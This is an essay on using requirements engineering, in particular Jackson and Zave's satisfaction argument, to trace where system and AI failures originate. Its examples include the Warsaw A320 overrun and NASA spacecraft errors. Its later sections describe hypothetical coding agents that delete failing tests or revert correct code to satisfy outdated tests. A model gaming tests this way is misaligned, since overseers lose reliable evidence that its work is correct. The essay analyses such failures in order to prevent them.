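# Using requirements engineering to find where AI specification failures originate

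## Requirements, specifications and assumptions about the world

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering concerned with what a system is for. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, describes it as finding out, weighing, writing down and revising the objectives a software system has to achieve. Engineers had known since the 1970s that poor requirements were a major cause of late, overpriced and disappointing software, and in the 1990s researchers formed a field around the problem, with its own conferences and journals.

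Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who worked together at AT&T Bell Laboratories, laid much of the field's groundwork. They started from a kind of failure that debugging does not catch. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) distinguishes this from ordinary programming errors, such as those in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine. In the cases that interested Jackson, the hardware works and the software meets its specification, but the result may still be a disaster because somebody misjudged what people needed or how the surroundings would behave.

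AI systems can fail in this way too. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply Jackson and Zave's framework to machine learning, where a system learns its behaviour from data instead of being programmed rule by rule. They find the framework's emphasis on assumptions more important there, since learned behaviour depends on often unwritten assumptions about the training data and the place of use. When such a system does the wrong thing, the fault may lie in what people asked for, in what the machine did, or in what people assumed about the world.

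### The world and the machine

According to van Lamsweerde, researchers before Jackson and Zave had many notations for requirements but little agreement on what the notations described. A diagram might show objects in the software or their real-world counterparts, and readers could not always tell which. In *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, Zave recalls that she and Jackson felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they had settled such basic matters.

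Requirements engineering distinguishes the machine from the world. The machine is the computer together with the software that developers will write for it. The world, or environment, is the part of reality that the machine interacts with and where people will notice and judge its effects. For a machine that controls a lift, the world includes the shaft, motor, doors, buttons and passengers. The boundary between machine and world depends on the job. For someone writing the core of an operating system, the other programs on the same computer are part of the world.

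What people want from a system concerns only the world outside the computer. Zave writes that, where requirements are concerned, the environment is "the only thing". For example, the owner of a building wants the lift to come when a passenger presses the button, and can say so without mentioning a computer.

The machine can affect the world only through events and states that belong to both, which Jackson calls shared phenomena. In a lift system, these include switching on the motor and the on or off state of a sensor at the second floor. Either the machine or the world controls each shared phenomenon. The machine controls the motor switch, while the world controls the sensor, because only the arrival of the lift car can change it. Many phenomena are not shared. For example, the machine cannot detect that a passenger has given up waiting and taken the stairs.

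A machine can bring about things it has no direct contact with by relying on cause and effect in the world. In a lift, the machine controls the motor, and the motor moves the car. If the motor starts while set to "up", the car begins to rise within 0.2 seconds. Where no such chain exists, no program will help. Jackson's example is an owner who wants the lift to cancel a request when the passenger who made it gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment doesn't detect who pressed which button, so the owner needs different equipment before any software can cancel the right request.

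Jackson and Zave use terms from grammar to distinguish two kinds of statement that can look alike. Indicative statements describe what is true whatever the machine does, while optative statements express a wish that the machine is supposed to make true. For an elevator, "the car moves only vertically" is indicative, and "the car comes when called" is optative. The indicative statements have to describe the world as it will be once the machine is running, which can be hard to predict. Jackson mentions traffic patterns and human habits, which are apt to change in response to a new system, and engineers who predict those changes wrongly end up with a false description of the world.

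### The satisfaction argument

A requirement (R) is a condition that people want to be true in the world. A specification (S) states, in terms of shared phenomena only, what the machine must do. A domain assumption (D) is a statement about how the world behaves that the designers rely on but the machine does not enforce.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) gives three tests that a precisely written wish must pass to count as a specification. It may mention only phenomena that the machine shares with its environment, it may constrain only those that the machine controls, and it may not depend on the future. The paper's example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. A visitor pushes the barrier halfway, after which it turns by itself and nudges the visitor in. The machine can detect coins and pushes, and can lock or unlock the barrier, but it cannot detect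 anyone entering.

One of the zoo's requirements is that entries never outnumber coins. This fails the first test, since entries are not shared, but two facts about the turnstile let the machine meet the requirement indirectly. Pushes and entries alternate, beginning with a push, so entries can never outnumber pushes. Nobody can push a locked barrier. The machine therefore only has to keep pushes from outnumbering coins, which it can do by locking the barrier whenever the two counts are equal. It has 760 milliseconds after a push to do so, because the turnstile's hydraulic damping guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before the next push. This time limit in the specification depends on the damping, so if the damping wears out, a machine that still locks on schedule will let people in free.

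The general form of this reasoning is the satisfaction argument:

D, S ⊨ R

This means that if the world behaves as D describes and the machine does what S specifies, then R holds. (Jackson writes E, for environment, in place of D.) The symbol ⊨ stands for entailment, and Jackson insists that R follow from D and S with no further knowledge of the world. If the argument also depends on the power being on, that assumption belongs in D.

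The lecture slides *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) use traffic lights as an example. The specification (S) is that crossing directions never show green together, and the requirement is that crossing traffic does not collide. Meeting the specification satisfies the requirement only under the domain assumptions (D) that drivers obey the lights and their cars work. The slides suggest avoiding these assumptions with steel walls that rise out of the road on red, or with lights that control the cars by radio, but either would still depend on working hardware and a power supply. Engineers can move some of the burden from D to S, at added expense, but some of D always remains.

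### A patient monitor

*A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (Gunter, Gunter, Jackson and Zave, 2000) condenses the framework and illustrates it with a hospital monitor. The machine has a buzzer at the nurses' station and a sensor that picks up sound from a patient's chest. Its purpose is to warn a nurse if the patient's heart stops.

| Phenomenon | Controlled by | Visible to the other side? |
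|---|---|---|
| The heartbeat; the nurse | World | No |
| Sound from the chest | World | Yes |
| The buzzer | Machine | Yes |
| Sensor data in memory | Machine | No |

Both things that matter to the hospital, the heart and the nurse, are in the top row, out of the machine's reach. Written out, the argument has these parts:

- **R:** if the patient's heart stops, a nurse receives a warning.
- **D1:** if the heart stops, the sound from the chest falls below a certain threshold for a certain time.
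- **D2:** whenever the buzzer sounds, a nurse is close enough to hear it.
- **S:** if the sound stays below that threshold for that time, the machine sounds the buzzer.

When the heart stops, the chest goes quiet (D1), the buzzer sounds (S) and a nurse hears it (D2), so R holds. D1 fails if a pump beside the bed is loud enough to keep the sensor's reading above the threshold, in which case the buzzer stays silent. D2 fails if the buzzer sounds but nobody is at the desk to hear it. In both cases the machine satisfies S, but the patient gets no help.

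The chest sound is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something people care about but the machine cannot observe. Jackson describes a real proxy that misled people during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when a control panel showed an open valve as shut. The indicator tracked the electric current in the magnet that worked the valve, not the valve's position.

The monitor also has a weakness in R, which omits the need for quiet on the ward. A buzzer that never stops would satisfy S and, given D, R as well, since a nurse would hear it when the heart stopped.

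Gunter and colleagues distinguish five artefacts in all: knowledge of the world (W, which plays the part of D), the requirements (R), the specification (S), the program (P), and the machine (M) that runs it. Their M is narrower than Jackson's "machine", which includes the program. The specification sits in the middle and divides the labour. Programmers have to show that P running on M does what S demands, and can ignore hearts and nurses while they do it. Requirements engineers have to show adequacy:

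for all events, W ∧ S ⇒ R

That is, in every possible course of events in which W and S are both true, R is true too.

Adequacy alone is too easy to achieve, because an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. A careless engineer could replace S with "the sound from the chest shall never fall below the threshold". Together with D1, this implies that the heart never stops. R then holds in every remaining case, so even a monitor that does nothing counts as adequate. Checking that W and the new S can both be true would not reveal the problem, because they can be for any patient whose heart keeps beating.

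Gunter and colleagues therefore add consistency conditions. W must be free of contradiction. For every input the world can produce, S must allow the machine at least one possible response, and every response S allows must be compatible with W. The careless specification fails because it allows no response to a silent chest, which the world can produce. A specification that required an hour of buzzing would fail on compatibility if W limited the battery to ten minutes.

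### Kinds of assumption

D1 and D2 can both be false, but for different reasons, and a hospital would guard against them differently. Van Lamsweerde divides D statements into three kinds, using an automatic handbrake as the running example.

Domain properties hold because of natural laws or physical constraints. For example, a heart that is not beating makes no heartbeat sound. Nobody can change a domain property by negotiation, though an engineer can state it incorrectly.

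Domain hypotheses also describe the world, but they may not hold. Van Lamsweerde's example is that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°. The monitor depends on several such hypotheses, including that the sensor stays on the patient's chest and that other noise in the room stays below the threshold. D1 is true only while these hypotheses hold, although it looks like a claim about physiology alone.

Expectations prescribe what people or devices outside the machine should do but the machine cannot make them do. For example, a driver is expected to press the accelerator when they want to start. D2 is also an expectation, since it requires a nurse to stay within earshot. Software cannot ensure this, but a staffing rota might. Van Lamsweerde notes that expectations can call for such measures, including written procedures for people to follow.

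The division matters for audit because an engineer can check a domain property once against established science, but needs to monitor hypotheses and expectations for as long as the system is in use. Van Lamsweerde observes that assumptions tend to be more volatile than other statements as the world changes.

### Reward functions, constraints and policies

So far we have assumed that a programmer reads S and writes a program to match it. Developers of learning systems often work differently, and three of their terms need explaining.

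A reward function is a rule that scores a system's behaviour during training. The system tries different actions, and a training procedure adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer does not specify what the system should do in each situation. Suppose a developer wanted to train the patient monitor on recordings instead of programming a threshold. The reward might be one point for each recorded cardiac arrest at which the buzzer sounds, minus a tenth of a point for each false alarm. Without the penalty, a buzzer that never stopped would get the maximum score.

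A constraint is a limit on behaviour that the developer states separately from the score, such as no more than two false alarms a night. The system can offset a penalty inside the reward function by earning reward elsewhere. With a penalty of a tenth of a point per false alarm, it still scores higher if it raises nine extra false alarms to detect one more arrest. A constraint is meant to rule out that trade however large the gain, although some training methods enforce it only on average, so the system can still exceed the limit on a single night.

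In machine learning, a policy is a mapping from what the system observes to what it does, learned through training. The monitor's policy would take in the last several seconds of chest sound and either sound the buzzer or stay silent. In a modern system the policy is typically a neural network, a very large collection of numbers, with no line that an engineer could compare with S. The reward function is normally no longer used once training ends and the monitor is on the ward, so the policy alone determines when the buzzer sounds.

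## Finding which part of the argument failed

When a system has done the wrong thing, the satisfaction argument narrows the failure to five possible origins. If R did not hold, then D was false, R does not follow from S and D, or the machine did not satisfy S because of a bad program or a faulty computer. If R did hold, it was the wrong requirement.

### Five possible origins

1. The requirement misstates what people need. The evidence is a record showing that R held, together with complaints from the people affected. The patient monitor whose buzzer never stops meets its requirement, but no ward would keep it.

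2. A domain assumption is false. The evidence is a measurement or recording of the world that contradicts D. The Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up on its first flight in 1996, used guidance software from the Ariane 4. As Easterbrook (2005) explains, engineers had left one numerical overflow unhandled because their analysis showed it to be physically impossible on the Ariane 4. On the Ariane 5 it happened.

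3. The requirement and the assumptions are right, but the specification does not guarantee the requirement. The evidence is a possible course of events in which D and S are both true and R is false. Engineers can find one on paper, without touching the machine. Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, describes a likely case, the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999. Engineers knew that the sensors in its legs gave a brief false touchdown signal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not describe this, and the designers made no provision for it. The software probably shut down the engines 40 metres up.

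4. The program does not meet the specification. The evidence is a log of inputs and outputs that S forbids, and the same thing happens when the program runs on a computer known to be sound. In 1999 an engineer entered a wrong constant in the navigation software of a Titan rocket, which then left a Milstar military satellite in a useless orbit.

5. The platform fails. The same program, given the same inputs, behaves correctly on sound hardware. In spacecraft, radiation can flip bits in the computer's memory. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, mention an anomaly of this type, after which the operators updated their recovery procedure.

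Comparing S with what the machine did at its interface shows whether the program or platform failed. If the two match, neither did, and the fault is in R, in D or in the reasoning that connects them to S. Jackson classes all three as requirements engineering errors. Several parts can fail together, so finding one fault does not rule out others.

### The Warsaw overrun

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and one passenger died. Requirements engineers often use the accident to illustrate a false domain assumption, usually simplifying the aircraft's logic to a rule that reverse thrust works only if the wheels are turning. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes more complicated logic.

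An A320 slows down after landing in three ways. Spoilers on the wings destroy lift, so the plane's weight settles on its wheels. Thrust reversers direct the engine exhaust forwards. The wheels have brakes. Spoilers and reversers could cause a crash if they deployed fully in flight, so the system released them only when its sensors indicated that the plane was on the ground.

| Device | Condition for use |
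|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Weight on both main landing-gear struts, or wheels on both sides turning at more than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Weight on both struts |
| Wheel brakes (normal mode) | Wheels on both sides turning at more than 80% of a computed reference speed |

"Weight" here means at least 6.3 tonnes on each strut, enough to compress it.

The requirement was roughly that spoilers and reversers should be available whenever the plane is on the runway, and never in the air. Strut compression and wheel speed are proxies for being on the runway, and the argument holds only if they are reliable in both directions. Compressed struts or fast-turning wheels have to mean that the plane is down, or the devices might deploy in flight. This assumption held at Warsaw. A plane rolling along the runway also has to have compressed struts and turning wheels, and for nine seconds it did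 not.

The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and were flying faster than normal, as their manual allowed. They expected a crosswind with some headwind, but a passing weather front had given them a tailwind. The plane came down banked to the right, and its right wheels touched first, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The left strut did not compress until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers were fully out two seconds after that, the brakes took about four seconds and full reverse thrust took five. The plane left the runway at 72 knots.

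Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated that when the nose wheel touched, the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes, which left only 9.3 tonnes on the landing gear. The two main struts together needed 12.6 tonnes. Leyman also estimated that even a landing with level wings would have delayed the braking sequence by about four seconds.

Wheel speed failed as a proxy because of aquaplaning. On a flooded runway, a tyre can slide on a layer of water without turning properly, so a speed sensor gives much the same reading as it would if the wheel were in the air. At Warsaw the water was about 3 millimetres deep, the tyres were worn, and the wheels were moving fast with little weight on them. The brakes also depended on wheel speed, and they had little grip once they did come on.

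How far aquaplaning explains the delay depends on details of the logic. In Leyman's description, one main wheel on the ground and turning fast enough would have released both the spoilers and the reversers, so the right side would have released them if it had not aquaplaned. According to the Main Commission, the spoilers needed fast wheels on both sides, and wheel speed had no effect on the reversers. In that case, a left wheel still in the air would have delayed both devices even on dry concrete. An analyst therefore needs the exact specification before deciding which assumption failed.

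On either description, the program and platform did what the designers intended. The devices stayed locked until the conditions were met and then deployed. The fault lay in the link between the sensor readings and the state of the plane. The pilots' manual obscured this link by listing "MLG touch down" (main landing gear touchdown) as a trigger for the spoilers, with no mention there of how the system detected touchdown. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin recommends pairing each such condition with a "sensed" version, such as "touchdown" with "sensed touchdown", which makes it obvious that the two can differ.

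### What spacecraft errors trace back to

One accident shows that false assumptions can be serious but not how common they are. Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory addressed that question in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993) by examining 387 software errors found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of these, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo were safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects.

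Lutz traced errors from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, then to the flaw in the development process that made the mistake likely. About half of the safety-related faults (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo) were functions the software performed incorrectly. Others were missing operations, wrong values in a condition or limit, and faulty interactions with other components.

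Many of these errors trace back to human mistakes made before coding, though from the code alone they would look like failures to meet the specification. Apart from the interface faults, the main cause was developers failing to recognise or understand a requirement. Nearly half of the safety-related errors of this type involved a missing requirement. The interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers. Errors that did not affect safety were more likely to begin in the design phase. Lutz and Mikulski later summarised the 1993 results as showing that most of the critical anomalies involved requirements or interfaces.

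Lutz and Mikulski found a different pattern in spacecraft after launch. Of 189 critical anomaly reports from seven missions, only 44 led to changes in the onboard software. Eleven of those changes added a new requirement, and none corrected an existing one. Seven of the new requirements dealt with rare events, such as debris that temporarily left a spacecraft unable to determine its position. The other four made up for failed or limited hardware. Lutz and Mikulski suggest that testing had already removed most of the requirements defects, and that the remaining gaps were hard to foresee. The study was small and all the spacecraft came from one laboratory, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere.

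Lutz and Mikulski's *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations* gives a wider count that also includes correct requirements that staff had misunderstood. New or misunderstood requirements account for 25 of the same 189 reports, and for 65 of 326 from tests of the Mars Exploration Rovers. Some of these were false alarms, in which the software met its requirements but surprised the person watching. On one spacecraft, "deploy" meant closing an instrument cover and "stow" meant opening it. Anyone using the five origins should therefore first check that something did fail. A confusing command can still cause a real failure later if the design assumes that operators know what it does.

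### Buyer and seller

Gunter and colleagues divide the work of proving the argument between a buyer, who commissions the system, and a seller, who builds it. The buyer has to show that S is adequate and consistent with W, and the seller that the program running on the machine meets S:

M ∧ P ⇒ S

The buyer is then responsible for errors in the requirement, the assumptions or the derivation of S, and the seller is responsible for a faulty program or platform. If noise from a pump keeps the patient monitor's buzzer from sounding when a heart stops, a seller that built exactly what S describes has met its obligation. The seller has failed to meet it if the sound drops below the threshold for the stated time and the buzzer stays silent.

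The Warsaw accident is harder to attribute to one party, because several parties had to keep the same assumption true. Leyman calculated that Airbus's braking logic would work at approach speeds up to 23 knots above normal. The Airbus manual limited crews to 15 knots above normal, which left a margin of 8 knots for gusts. Lufthansa's own manual allowed 20, which left only 3, and Leyman considered that too little in winds of perhaps 30 knots. On the day, the crew came over the runway at 29 knots above normal, more than any of these limits.

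The division of obligations is also a poor guide to who was best placed to notice a mistake. A hospital may never have measured how loud its pumps are, while the seller has installed monitors beside hundreds of similar pumps. The hospital is still responsible for the assumption, but it would be sensible to ask the seller about it.

### Why the repair does not settle the origin

The fact that engineers fixed a problem by changing the software is not reliable evidence that the software was at fault. Leyman's calculations for Warsaw show why. Each gives the distance from the start of the runway at which the plane would have stopped if only one factor had been different. The available length was 2,830 metres.

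| Change | What it alters | Stopping distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3,160 |
| No delay to spoilers and brakes, with one main wheel and the nose wheel as the trigger | S | 2,745 |
| Airspeed at 50 feet only 20 knots above normal | D (what the crew does) | 2,700 |
| Ordinary wet-runway friction | D (state of the runway and tyres) | 2,910 |

Either a change to the specification or a change in what the crew did would have prevented the overrun. Better friction would also have been enough if Leyman's reading of the logic is right. Without aquaplaning, the wheels would have spun up sooner and released the spoilers, and the plane would have stopped at around 2,350 metres. The last row leaves out this effect, so it makes better friction look insufficient.

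R could also be repaired. Lufthansa's manual gave landing distances for tailwinds of up to 10 knots. Under the existing logic, a plane landing with its wings level, at that limit and 20 knots above normal speed, would have stopped in 2,225 metres. An airline could therefore require the braking system to work only within those limits, and have crews abandon any landing outside them. According to Leyman's informal contacts, Lufthansa temporarily changed what it expected of pilots by advising them to use less flap in extreme weather, while Airbus changed the specification by adding logic that reduced lift at touchdown.

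Spacecraft engineers have less choice, since they can rarely replace a part after launch. When the star tracker on Deep Space 1 failed in 1999, the spacecraft could no longer determine which way it was pointing, so engineers made up for the broken hardware by reprogramming the camera to do the tracker's job. Of the 25 requirements-related reports from spacecraft in flight, staff resolved 11 by changing software, seven by changing procedures and three by improving documents. They made no changes for the other four.

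A new procedure is easy to add, but it is less dependable than a software change because it adds an expectation to D, and people do not always follow procedures. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, therefore recommend changing the software where an error would have severe consequences. Their advice is about choosing a repair, and it applies wherever the failure originated.

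The same accident can also have a different origin depending on how D is worded. Suppose the assumption behind the A320's logic was that any plane on the runway has weight on both struts. That was false at Warsaw, so the origin is a false assumption. Now suppose the assumption was only that a plane landing at normal speed with level wings has weight on both struts. Nothing at Warsaw contradicted this, but it does not cover a fast landing on one side, so the origin is that the specification fails to guarantee the requirement.

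An analyst who reconstructs D after an accident can pick either wording. The Mars Polar Lander failure can be disputed in a similar way, because its software also had a general requirement to guard against premature touchdown signals. If that requirement counts as part of S, the program did not meet its specification. A statement of R, D and S written before the accident would settle such disputes, or at least show that nobody had considered the case.

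### Leveson's objection to root causes

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, objects to explaining an accident by a single root cause. She examined five spacecraft losses, including Ariane 5, Mars Polar Lander and Milstar. The technical details had little in common, but the organisations had similar weaknesses, such as complacency about software, poor communication and unclear responsibility.

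In the Milstar case, the wrong constant explains how the rocket lost control but not why nobody caught the error. The investigators could not find anyone in charge of the whole software development process. The programme office had halved its support for monitoring software development and testing since 1994. On launch day, the software reported a roll rate of zero when it should have registered the Earth's rotation, and nobody was responsible for checking. Correcting the constant would not have fixed these gaps in oversight, so another error could have gone unnoticed in the same way.

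Leyman reached a similar conclusion about Warsaw using a US Air Force definition of cause. It counts anything whose correction would have prevented the accident or reduced the harm. The crew's decisions, the aircraft's design and the state of the runway all qualify, and Leyman saw no point in trying to isolate one.

A defender of the five origins can reply that they are meant only to identify false statements and invalid steps in an argument, and that one accident may involve several. An investigator can find that the Titan's program did not meet its specification without blaming the engineer who typed the constant or ending the inquiry there. Lutz's three steps show how the inquiry can continue from the fault in the program.

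The approach also suits the accidents that concern Leveson most. In most of the software-related cases Leveson knew of, the components met their specifications and the harm came from how they behaved together. A search for a broken part will find nothing in such a case, but an investigator can still check the assumptions and the derivation of S for errors.

Leveson's objection still applies to organisational problems. Overwork or a missing process owner appears in the satisfaction argument only if someone has written the corresponding expectation into D, such as that a second engineer checks every constant before launch. A team complacent enough to skip that check is unlikely to have written that expectation down.

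## Where reward functions, training data and learned models fit

To apply the five origins to a system that learned its behaviour, an analyst must first decide which of its parts correspond to R, D, S and the program. The reward function guides training, and the finished machine may never use it, so it is a doubtful choice for S even though it is where developers write down what they want. Researchers who have tried to fit learned systems into Jackson and Zave's framework disagree about what S should be instead.

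### From requirement to behaviour

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read and edit files and run commands. Suppose its developers train it on practice tasks that each contain a program, a user's request and some tests, which are programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected answers. The agent earns one point if every test passes at the end, and nothing otherwise. After training, an online shop uses the agent to maintain its checkout.

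The machine here is the model and the software that carries out its commands. The shop's files, staff and customers belong to the world. The agent can read the request, the files and the output of its commands, but cannot observe whether customers pay the right price.

The chain from requirement to behaviour looks like this:

1. **Requirement:** the checkout does what the shop needs.
2. **Behaviour specification:** the agent changes the code to do what the user asked, and does not tamper with tests to make them pass.
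3. **Training objective:** the practice tasks, with one point for passing all the tests.
4. **Policy:** the learned mapping from the request, files and command output to the next edit or command.
5. **Deployed behaviour:** the edits and commands the agent actually makes at the shop.

Each step depends on at least one assumption.

| Step | Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement to behaviour specification | Users ask for what they need | The owner asks for 10% off large orders and forgets to exclude gift cards |
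| Behaviour specification to training objective | The tests capture the user's need | The tests cover three orders, and the agent writes code that recognises only those three |
| | The agent leaves the tests alone | The agent deletes a test that fails |
| Training objective to policy | A policy that scores well in practice also follows the behaviour specification elsewhere | The agent has learned to satisfy any test it finds, including wrong ones |
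| Policy to deployed behaviour | The agent works with the tools and permissions it had in training | The shop connects it to a live customer database, where mistakes are permanent |

The two assumptions about tests are of different kinds. One, that the tests capture the user's need, is an ordinary domain assumption. Passing tests are a proxy for working software, as the sound from the chest is a proxy for a heartbeat. The other, that the agent leaves the tests alone, is a claim about the machine. An agent that can edit the test files controls them, so by Jackson and Zave's criteria the ban on tampering belongs in S. Developers who merely assume the agent won't tamper are relying on good behaviour from the system they are trying to train. The patient monitor did not have this problem, because its buzzer could not change the sound from the patient's chest.

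Developers can make the second assumption true in the training environment by scoring the agent with a copy of the tests that it cannot access. Code written to recognise three particular orders would still pass, because it does not rely on tampering.

### Why a correct reward is not enough

Because the reward acts only during training, even a faultless one can leave the developers with the wrong policy. Suppose they have solved both problems with the tests, so that in every training task the tests are complete and correct and the agent cannot change them. Two different policies could still earn full marks, one that does what the user asks and one that makes whatever tests it finds pass. They behave the same way in training because the tests always agree with the request.

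The shop then asks for the sales tax in its checkout to be raised from 19% to 20%, but an old test still expects 19%. The first agent changes the rate and reports that the test is out of date. The second sees the test fail and changes the rate back to 19%. The reward function scored every practice task correctly, so no correction to those scores would have distinguished the two agents.

With ordinary software, the seller must show that the program running on the machine meets the specification, S. A learned agent runs a policy instead, which nobody derived from S. The developers know how the policy scored on the tasks they tried, but those scores would guarantee that it meets S only if the tasks covered every relevant situation the agent could face.

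Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, compare AI development with the engineering of critical systems such as aircraft controls. Engineers of those systems show that an implementation meets its specification largely by understanding how it works in every circumstance, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider seldom feasible for learned behaviour. They report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify the implementation, even though engineers use fairly elementary methods, mainly code review, automated analysis and testing. They trace the failures of modern aircraft to requirements that engineers had not properly validated. Machine learning therefore makes it harder to verify the implementation, the step that has been most reliable in aviation, and engineers still have to do the difficult work of validating requirements.

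Bloomfield and Rushby see a further problem with foundation models, which developers train for general use and other companies build into products. The developer (the seller) usually does not know where the model will be used, so those companies (the buyers) have to describe the environment (D), write the requirements (R) and look for hazards. By the time they state R or D, the developer has already built much of the machine.

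### What counts as the specification

Nobody can write an exact rule for which images contain a stop sign. In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, Berry (2022) therefore asks what kind of specification (S) could determine whether an AI does such a task correctly. Berry answers that S consists of the measures people use to evaluate the system, the values they will accept for those measures, and the facts about the system's context that they need to judge those values.

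Berry's example is a program that searches for stop signs in 1,000 images, of which 200 contain one. It returns 400 images, and 190 of them contain a stop sign.

- **Recall**, the share of stop-sign images that it found, is 190/200 = 95%.
- **Precision**, the share of returned images that are correct, is 190/400 = 47.5%.
- **Summarization**, the share of images that people no longer have to look at, is 1 − 400/1,000 = 60%.

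Whether the same program with the same scores is acceptable depends on how it is used. If it collects training images for a second program, these figures may be acceptable, because people can go through the 400 images and throw out the 210 wrong ones much faster than they could search all 1,000. If it runs in a self-driving car, nobody has time to check its output. More than half of its detections would be false, and cars that stop for no reason can get hit from behind.

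Even the favourable verdict depends on what share of the signs people find by hand, which Berry had to guess. Berry's criterion is that recall after checking should be higher than people's recall by hand. Checking removes wrong images but cannot recover the ten signs that the program missed, so recall stays at 95%. That meets the criterion if people find fewer than 95% of the signs, but Berry thinks they probably find about 99%.

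Berry puts the training data in S, and puts in D the claim that the data are true and representative of the real world. Representativeness also matters for the evaluation images. The program wrongly returned 210 of the 800 images without a stop sign, or about 26%. If only one in a hundred images from a car's camera contained a stop sign, and the program's error rates stayed the same, its precision would drop from 47.5% to about 3.5%.

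Under this kind of S, one missed sign does not show that the program broke its specification, so an investigator with the log of a single crash would also need error counts from many images. Vogelsang and Borg (2019), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, concluded from interviews with four data scientists that requirements engineers have to understand such measures to write good requirements. Berry's R is also narrower than Jackson's. It requires the program to return only images with stop signs, as well as a person would, which still describes the machine's output. Road users want cars to stop at the signs, and that takes further assumptions about brakes and other drivers.

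Kästner (2025), in the textbook *Machine Learning in Production*, argues that machine learning is closer to requirements engineering than to writing code. Requirements engineers use interviews to work out what would suit the users, much as a training procedure finds a rule that fits its examples. The examples can therefore count as a partial specification. Asking whether they are representative is like asking whether the engineers consulted everyone affected.

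Kästner also suggests that the learned model can be seen as the specification, since generating the running software from it is usually straightforward. On that view, a learned system can hardly break its specification. If a coding agent deletes tests, it is doing what its model specifies, so the specification must be wrong. This view fairly describes where the difficult decisions happen, but it erases the difference between a bad specification and a program that violates a good one. It also makes the specification hard for people to understand because, as Kästner notes, most learned models are hard to interpret.

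Bennaceur and colleagues use S for the choice of data, the configuration of the model and its integration with the rest of the system. In their example, an automatic braking system, S covers both a learned pedestrian detector and a conventionally programmed brake controller. This is convenient for repair because S includes everything the engineers can change. But engineers can't check a log against a list of data and settings, because the list doesn't specify what the machine should do. Bennaceur and colleagues also use S for the system's behaviour, which they acknowledge is often underspecified when it is learned.

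These choices affect the diagnosis. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants, trained on the CVs of people it had hired before. The tool learned to give lower ratings to CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The data may have accurately recorded whom Amazon had hired, but they were a poor guide to who would be good at the job. On Berry's account, the fault was a false assumption that the data were representative. If training data are requirements, Amazon stated the wrong requirement. If selecting data is part of S, the specification was at fault.

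The boundary of the machine also affects how a failure is classified. In *Gathering Requirements*, a 2023 Carnegie Mellon University lecture on machine learning in products, the specification for a lane-keeping system includes a detector that accurately identifies lane markings. Students are later asked what they are assuming about the correctness of a model's predictions. A missed marking violates S if the detector is part of the machine, but if the machine is only the steering controller, the missed marking shows that an assumption about its input was false.

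For tracing failures, it is best to use S as Jackson and Zave do, to mean a statement of what the machine must do at its interface. The behaviour specification comes closest to this, although such documents often include statements about what users need, which belong in R. Where nobody can state an exact rule, Berry's measures and thresholds can stand in for one. The policy then takes the place of the program, and the training objective is what the developers used to produce it. If an agent deletes a test when its behaviour specification forbids this, the failure has the fourth origin, a program that does not meet S, even though no programmer made a coding mistake. The failure of Amazon's tool has the second origin, a false assumption about the data.

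### Goals that belong to the machine

*Superintelligence Safety* (Kaindl and Ferdigg, 2019) applies requirements engineering to a machine far more intelligent than people. A common worry is that such a machine would do what people said instead of what they meant. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips. Kaindl and Ferdigg regard that instruction as an imprecise requirement, and believe they were the first to call superintelligence safety a requirements problem.

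They do not expect better notation to solve it. Formal logic would make the request less ambiguous, but somebody would still have to connect the symbol for "paperclip" to real objects, and the list of conditions could still be incomplete. Existing methods work well for some proposed safeguards, such as constraints that confine the machine, limit its abilities or shut it down when a test detects dangerous activity. Choosing the machine's motivations is harder because the theory does not include the machine's own goals.

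To show this, Kaindl and Ferdigg use a revised version of the satisfaction argument that Ivan Jureta and colleagues published in 2008. In simplified form it is:

K, P |~ G, Q, A

K stands for the domain assumptions. P is the plan that engineers have to find, and it serves the same purpose as S. The other letters stand for different parts of what people want. G is their goals. Q is quality constraints and "softgoals", which are goals with no precise test, such as ease of use. A is their attitudes, by which they rank the alternatives and make some requirements optional.

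The symbol |~ is weaker than ⊨. It means that the conclusion is reasonable given what is known now, but new information could overturn it. For example, if code passes its tests, it is reasonable to conclude that it works, until someone learns that the agent rewrote the tests. Jureta and colleagues thought strict entailment was unrealistic in practice.

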